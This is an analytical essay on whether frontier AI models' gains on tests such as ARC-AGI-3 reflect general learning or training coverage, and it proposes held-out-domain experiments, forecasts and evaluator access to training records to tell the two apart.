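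Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. He thought earlier models could only retrieve stored patterns, while o3 could search for new combinations of them as it worked on a puzzle.

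But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The hidden puzzles had different rules, so o3 could not have memorised their answers from the training puzzles. It had still practised this kind of puzzle, so its score doesn't show what a model could do without specific training.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. The best commercial model reached 37.6% by the end of the year, according to ARC Prize (2025). OpenAI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

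ARC Prize had meanwhile found signs that models had been trained on ARC-AGI material. When it gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, matching ARC-AGI's colour code. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they couldn't tell whether developers had included it on purpose or how much it had raised scores. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code without its developers intending it.

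Deliberate practice would matter more than leaked puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of practice puzzles, most hidden ones would resemble something the model had practised, even if none had leaked.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. After each action, the player sees the resulting grid before choosing the next action. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

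In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, then work out that the aim is to reproduce the pattern shown in the corner of the screen. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, describes several precautions against preparing systems for it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. ARC Prize treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private: ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models but doesn't publish them. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately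 different from them.

Some of the difficulty may come from spatial reasoning rather than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering rules in text games, tried to separate the two by rewriting five of the public games as text. The conversion could only be rough because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. If people needed *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needed *a*, the agent's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a limited bonus for using fewer actions than people. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

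Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels of such a game.

| Level | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | 40 | 81% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 |

Its score for the game is (1 × 25 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 81) / 15, or 26.4%. An agent that finished all five levels but took twice as many actions as people on each would get almost the same score, 25%. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed to solve the later levels or solved every level inefficiently.

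ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise agents that try everything until something works. The best system in a summer 2025 preview of the test scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and explored as many of them as it could.

The formula doesn't count thinking. A model can reason for thousands of words before each move at no cost to its score.

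ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI has estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Low scores from good programmers

The table shows the main results of 2026 on the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
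| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The spring results count against treating gains in programming or security as a sign of general learning ability. Opus 4.7 had just improved greatly at programming, and GPT-5.5 was ahead of Epoch AI's trend in security. Yet GPT-5.5's score on the games was what an agent would get for finishing only the tutorial level, at human efficiency, in about one game out of 15, if every game had five levels.

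For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers went through 160 replays of the two models on the public games. They used coding agents to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of error:

- The model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and had seen by its sixth that another applied paint. It never put the two together to copy the pattern.
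- The model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted moves on that theory.
- The model finished a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character, but still finished the first level in 37 actions. The second level required it to push shapes into place. It kept clicking and never recovered.

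The two models also failed differently. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea among many others but didn't act on it.

These errors are close to what critics of the AGI claim would predict. Programming gives a model a lot of practice at testing guesses, and here two models that program well didn't test theirs properly. But the harness may have caused some of the errors.

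### What the harness does to the score

OpenAI made this argument on 29 July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

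OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had not retrained the model, so the official score had understated what it could already do.

Lost memory could explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to questions it had nearly answered. It explains Opus 4.7's failure in ka59 less well, because that model carried its wrong theory from one level to the next.

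The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5's recent score of 30.2%. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games. The official scores may also have been unfair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

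Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He said it is fair to use settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3, but not software made specially for the test.

ARC Prize had good reason to rule out special software. Before the launch, it asked researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently included strategies that suited only some games. Much outside research also relies on the public games. *VISTA* (2026), *Schema* (2026) and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) test agents on the 25 public games, so none can show how an agent would do on the hidden ones.

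ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses when OpenAI released it on 3 September, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

Astra did almost as well with the adapter when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none". It scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness at the same setting. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the difference may come from how the adapter handles the earlier conversation.

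According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same simple conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under the Standard conditions. OpenAI regards the memory features as part of how its models normally work, since it trains and sells the models with them.

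Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection, that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it. This is compatible with Chollet's remark that the settings are open to everyone, because any OpenAI customer can turn them on but Anthropic can't use them for Claude. So 99.9% is a poor number for comparing Astra with Opus 5, and 62.7% is better. Live Science also reports that researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, but the differences ARC Prize describes between the harnesses concern memory.

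The adapter seems like a fairer way to judge whether Astra can learn new games. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and ARC Prize didn't make its human testers rely on notes. The adapter also worked on nearly all the hidden games, unlike the Duke harness. The hidden games are harder for people too, so even the lower score is probably better than an average person's, if OpenAI's estimate of 48% is roughly right.

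### Fewer actions than people

In a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even when AI systems solved a game, they would need many more actions than people. It now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

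The baseline is the median for people who finished each level, which makes it harder to beat because it leaves out those who gave up. But ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took, so they had good reason to press keys quickly and see what happened. Astra could think for as long as it liked before every move. The comparison shows that Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but not that it needed less thought.

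Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With another harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to fight and to predict the guards' patrols, and compared the programs' predictions with what happened on screen. This looks like the habit of checking guesses that programming teaches, which the models from the spring had mostly failed to show.

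ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of controls, whereas much real work has none of these. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the grid games cover very few of those skills.

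Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A sceptic might say that ARC Prize changes its standard whenever a model meets it, but Chollet set this criterion long before Astra. Under it, how hard it becomes to make the next test matters more than whether a model has solved the last one. ARC Prize has not announced a fourth version. It says it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself, neither of which is easy for ordinary people.

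### Practice on similar games

Astra's score would be weaker evidence of general learning if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, and there are reasons to suspect it did. ARC Prize believes that this kind of practice helped models on the first two versions. The games suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether a player has finished a level, and 25 of them have been public since March. By July, OpenAI was studying its models' replays in detail.

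OpenAI's launch post says only that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". That statement covers the harness but not the model's training. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3 on ARC puzzles. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra was trained on similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* promises to discount such preparation only "to the extent possible".

If the hidden games are as different from the public ones as ARC Prize says, practice on copies of the public games shouldn't be enough to do well on them. However, the semi-private games pass through a company's servers whenever ARC Prize tests that company's models, which ARC Prize acknowledges as a small risk of leakage. The published results contain no evidence that OpenAI used those games.

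Astra's other scores are mixed evidence that it has become better at learning in general. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.9. A model that had become much better at learning in general might have gained more. But the score on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks done through typed commands, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%, so the improvement wasn't confined to games.

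Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that models reason well only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where a program can check the answers. If Astra had no special practice, this claim is too strong, because Astra learned games that required almost no specialised knowledge. Its result is compatible with the claim if it practised on many similar games, since that practice would have supplied the missing knowledge. Either way, Astra could learn new games within a family of games. In Chollet's terms, this is system-centric generalisation, and whether it is also developer-aware depends on what OpenAI prepared Astra for.

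### Remembering from one task to the next

Successful players usually finished an ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes. A model has to remember what it learned on earlier levels, but every game is new, so forgetting the previous game barely hurts its performance. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a model can get better at a job over weeks, an ability Patel finds lacking in the models he works with.

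Models have become much better at using the text they are given. In one test, a model must retrieve the right one of eight similar items from a text of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and Astra 96.3%. This supports Amodei's argument that a long context can replace some learning on the job, at least when the model only has to look something up.

A long project eventually overflows even a large context. Compaction helps, but OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. OpenAI has therefore given Astra a way to keep notes and search its earlier work when it writes software. With only its own notes, in the Standard harness, Astra scored 37 points lower than with the adapter, so it probably often failed to write down something it later needed.

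A model that stored what it learned in its parameters would remember more like people do, but new training can damage old skills, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues found no lasting memory of this kind in GPT-5. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not evidence that this has changed, because a model can play the games without updating its parameters.

Longer, open-ended work also tests whether a model learns from criticism. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes a preprint in which AI agents spent six days and up to $3,000 doing research on their own. They could read the literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' comments, and their papers were rejected. Because the agents had access to the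 comments, a lack of memory doesn't fully explain the problem.

### Learning from a few examples

The first two ARC tests already measure learning from very few examples, typically three per puzzle. On these tests, the best models now do about as well as people, and OpenAI lists Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. But a model that has practised on many similar puzzles learns less from those three examples than its score suggests, because it may only have to recognise which familiar kind of rule they illustrate.

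A system called CompressARC avoids this problem by learning from each puzzle alone, with no pretraining and no collection of other puzzles. It has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it sets them randomly and then adjusts them until it finds a compact description of the puzzle's grids, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Its designers did build in some assumptions about grids. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

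Its scores are far below Astra's, but they show that a very small system can learn something from a few examples. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition combined the two approaches by training on artificial puzzles beforehand and then adjusting its parameters to each new puzzle. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

How efficiently Astra learns depends on what counts as experience. If only moves within each game count, it learns faster than people. Chollet's definition also counts all the relevant practice beforehand, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to calculate efficiency that way. People aren't beginners either, since they bring years of experience, including with other games.

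OpenAI gives another example of a model learning an unfamiliar game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the period covered by the model's training data. This is good evidence that the model can handle new material, but the game is a sequel to one that players had written about for years, and the model could also read the game's own text. ARC-AGI-3 provides neither kind of help, so Astra's result is the stronger evidence if Astra didn't practise on similar games.

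## Tests that would separate transfer from broad training

Astra's skill at new games and Mythos Preview's skill at security each have two possible explanations. One is broad transfer, where training on other kinds of task produced the skill. The other is broad coverage, where developers trained the model on so much that the training already included something close to the skill. Under either explanation, new models should keep improving in surprising places, so another surprising improvement does little to show which explanation is correct.

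A gain on a task that the developer says it didn't train the model to do is only weak evidence of transfer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks transfer and coverage by broad training are equally likely explanations, and that the gain had a probability of 0.8 under transfer and 0.6 under coverage. Their belief in transfer should rise from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If outsiders have verified that training left out the whole domain, a gain is unlikely under coverage, with a probability of perhaps 0.1, and belief in transfer should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

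With the same illustrative numbers, checking the training also makes a failure more informative. If the model doesn't improve in a domain verified to be absent from its training, belief in transfer falls to 18%, compared with 33% when nobody has checked. The check doesn't have to be perfect. Even with a one-in-five chance that it missed training on the domain, a gain would raise belief in transfer to 80%.

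If unverified gains are independent, seven of them would raise belief in transfer to 88%, nearly as high as one verified gain would. But if the developer trained the model on almost everything, all seven would probably appear together, and the other six would add very little evidence beyond the first.

### Removing a domain from the training data

The most direct way to hold out a domain is to remove all text about it from a model's training data. Researchers can then test that model against one trained the same way on the unfiltered data. The filtered model should keep much of the skill if transfer is broad, and lose most of it if coverage explains the skill. Briakou and colleagues ran a small version of this test by removing translated sentences from PaLM's data.

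In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a whole subject from the training data to see whether a developer could release a model openly without giving it knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and the strictest version deleted everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the final stage, a looser version had a second model review the flagged documents, and deleted about half as many as the strictest version did there. Even with that review, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

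O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions used as a harmless proxy for the dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a weaker effect from similar filtering, which removed about a third of its model's advantage over guessing on questions about dangerous weapons.

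Hundreds of billions of tokens about other things didn't make up for the missing text, which seems to favour coverage. But the questions depend heavily on facts, and skill can't supply a missing fact. A skilled historian who has never read about a particular battle can't work out its date. Skill may help more with tasks that depend less on facts. A programmer who has never read a security report won't know the names of famous bugs, but may still notice that a program writes past the end of a list.

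*Deep Ignorance* contains some evidence for this distinction. When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so filtering had removed the facts but left at least some of the ability to work with them. A fair test of transfer would therefore supply the facts and measure how well the model uses them.

For security, a developer could remove vulnerability reports, exploits and security lessons from one model's pretraining data, then train it and an unfiltered model on the same ordinary programming tasks. Testers would give both models a short handbook of known techniques and ask them to attack programs with unreported bugs. If the filtered model did nearly as well as the other, its skill must have come mostly from programming and the handbook. If it did far worse, Mythos Preview's skill probably depended on security material in its pretraining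 data, whether or not Anthropic also trained it on security tasks.

It is hard to decide where the held-out domain ends. Many ordinary bug reports describe flaws that an attacker could use. A filter that keeps them leaves security material in the training data, but deleting them also removes material about programming, and that loss could explain a low score. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little, which is better for safety than for testing transfer.

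Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In Briakou and colleagues' experiment, filtering the training data reduced performance less as the models grew. A leading developer would have to pretrain a large model twice to find out, and the second model would bring in no revenue.

*Deep Ignorance* also reports that the filtered models resisted relearning the subject even after training on up to 300 million tokens about it, roughly the length of 2,000 books, counting repeated text. A person would know something about the subject after reading just a few of those books. The models were small and far from the best of their time, but the result fits Sutskever's and Patel's complaint that models need too much data to learn anything new.

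### Training only on old text

Researchers can use text from before a subject existed instead of deleting the subject. For example, they could train a model only on books printed before 1914, which contain no Python, then give it a programming manual and a few worked examples and ask it to write new programs. If transfer is broad, a good enough model should manage simple programs, and larger models should need fewer examples. If coverage explains the programming skill of current models, the model should make almost no progress until it is trained on a lot of code.

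Even this domain isn't perfectly held out, because Ada Lovelace published a procedure for Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in 1843, and old books contain plenty of logic, ciphers and step-by-step calculation. But none of that amounts to practice at modern programming.

Several groups have built historical language models. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that had been added to the scans later.

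Teaching such a model to follow instructions is harder, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from pre-1913 documents and rejected any answer that used words missing from its source, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". But they used Claude to write the first thousand questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

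To see whether later knowledge had leaked in, the researchers measured how well each model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. They used the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a description with the model's predictions, which is lower when the predictions are better. For the historical models, this number rose for events after their cutoff dates, while for a modern Llama model it stayed fairly flat. But another historical model, Talkie-1930, could name the US president of 1936, even though its training text was supposed to end in 1930, so it may have picked up other later knowledge too.

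Luo and colleagues also compared the models on three standard tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene. Random guessing would get about 25% on each test.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
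| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie-1930 did slightly better than GPT-2 XL, a modern-text model about an eighth of its size, but both old-text models were far behind Qwen3-4B. Some of the gap comes from questions about later discoveries and inventions. Luo and colleagues warn that modern tests make it hard to separate poor reasoning from unfamiliarity with the modern world.

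The test format also matters. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text ranked first when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers. A historical model might therefore fail a programming test because it is bad at producing answers, even if it could recognise a correct program.

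These models are too weak for us to learn much from a failure. A model that barely beats guessing on hard school science questions would probably fail at programming whether or not transfer is broad. The supply of surviving old text is also limited, and TypewriterLM's collection is about a tenth the size of what O'Brien and colleagues trained on. A fairer comparison would use a model of the same size trained on the same amount of modern text, with all code removed, so that a shortage of data would affect both. A success would be much more informative, because programming didn't yet exist when the old text was written, and hardly any domain could be held out more thoroughly.

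### Predicting scores in advance

Neither of these methods works on existing commercial models. Researchers can instead choose a new domain, predict a model's score from its results in other domains, and publish the prediction before running the test. This stops people from fitting their explanation to the result.

Suppose testers collect the minutes of residents' meetings and ask models which decisions the residents later reversed. The testers can check the answers against later minutes, and few developers are likely to have prepared their models for this task. The testers fit a curve relating older models' scores on this test to their scores on a general index, then use it to predict a new model's score on the test. If general ability matters most, the prediction should be close. If training coverage matters most, the new model should score below the curve in domains far from its training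 and above it in domains close to its training.

Such a prediction can be more precise when the index follows the test more closely. If models' scores on a test typically differ from their average by 10 points, a forecast from an index with correlation *r* will typically be off by about 10 × √(1 − *r*²) points. The highest correlation between Epoch AI's index and one of its component tests is 0.96, which gives a typical error of under 3 points. The lowest is 0.46, which gives an error of nearly 9 points, hardly better than predicting the average for every model. Forecasts for a new test would probably be worse, because these tests helped to determine the index.

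The ADELE project predicts whether a model will answer each question correctly. It rates the question's demands on 18 scales and compares the ratings with a profile of the model's abilities. In 2025 its researchers reported that these predictions were correct about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed, because always predicting success is right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly.

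Astra barely beats GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, but it scored about eight times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the same harness. A forecaster who relied on the index would have been far off. An error that large would show that the index leaves something out, but not whether the missing factor is practice at similar games or better learning.

Even repeated accurate forecasts wouldn't prove transfer, since scale alone could produce them. Forecasters would also need to know how much each model had practised in each domain. They could then check whether the general index or the amount of related practice better predicted the scores.

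### Giving outsiders access to training records

Only the developers have that information. An independent evaluator with access to the training records could answer a separate question for each meaning of "without specific training":

- How much of the pretraining text is about the domain?
- How many training tasks rewarded the skill, or a close neighbour of it such as repairing insecure code?
- Did the developer use tests of the skill to decide how to train the model?

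The training records should contain many tasks that closely resemble the test if coverage explains a gain, but few if transfer does, in which case the gain should have followed training on something else.

This kind of access became more likely in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He wants them to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated training practices. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For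 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The commitment is about safety, so it doesn't require anyone to find out where a model's skills came from. But Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is about training, and an evaluator who can check safety training could probably check that statement too.

Anthropic began to carry out the commitment in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how models were trained.

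Publishing what evaluators learn is harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company can't share publicly, because such information may be commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

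In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a description that would fit a list of training tasks well.

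For Mythos Preview, the public might get a conclusion without the evidence, such as "the model practised repairing insecure programs but not attacking them". That would still be far better than the company's word, though it would depend on someone's judgement about which of perhaps millions of tasks count as security. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both it and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

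OpenAI's arrangement is more divided. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each gets what its study needs, which can include training data, source code and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This study comes closest to what a test of transfer needs, though its purpose isn't to explain how the model acquired its skills.

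In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which could weaken trust in favourable findings. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, which would at least make such access less dependent on a company's goodwill.

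### What people have said would change their minds

Some people in this debate have named results that would satisfy them. Patel would need to see AI completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and Chollet would need to see that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They drew up ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solving original puzzles in it, writing long programs without bugs from an ordinary description, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

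A bet like this is valuable because neither side can change the standard later. But it depends only on what AI can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. A developer could win it for Brundage by training a model on each of the ten tasks, and a sceptic could lose and still believe that the model succeeded because its training covered those tasks. Patel's standard has the same limitation, since a company could in principle build enough training environments to automate nearly every job.

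Other conditions follow from people's arguments, even if they haven't stated them. Patel thinks developers wouldn't pay for so much practice if their models could learn on the job. If a developer stopped buying environments for office work and its models kept getting better at unfamiliar office jobs, Patel would have to reconsider. Amodei's main doubt is about work that is hard to verify. If models continued to improve at programming for years while their novels and long-term plans stayed mediocre, he should be less confident in generalisation.

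### Google DeepMind's proposal

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how close AI systems are to human cognitive ability. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

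Testers would first give a system many tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in difficulty and format, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

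The result is a profile with a separate score for each faculty, so strengths can't hide a weakness as they can in Hendrycks and colleagues' total score. DeepMind's researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some work that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half of the people sampled on each one.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* finds large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google announced the paper together with a public competition on Kaggle, its data-science site, to build some of the missing tests. A good test of learning could be especially useful, because learning is the faculty that matters most for the dispute about transfer.

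But the proposal deliberately measures what a system can do, not how it does it, and "held out" here means that the system hasn't seen the particular test questions. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar learning tasks. The researchers also want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and accept that a better harness could make the same model appear more intelligent. To use the profiles as evidence of transfer, someone would have to compare them with the training records and check whether a model's learning score holds up on kinds of task that its developer never trained it on.
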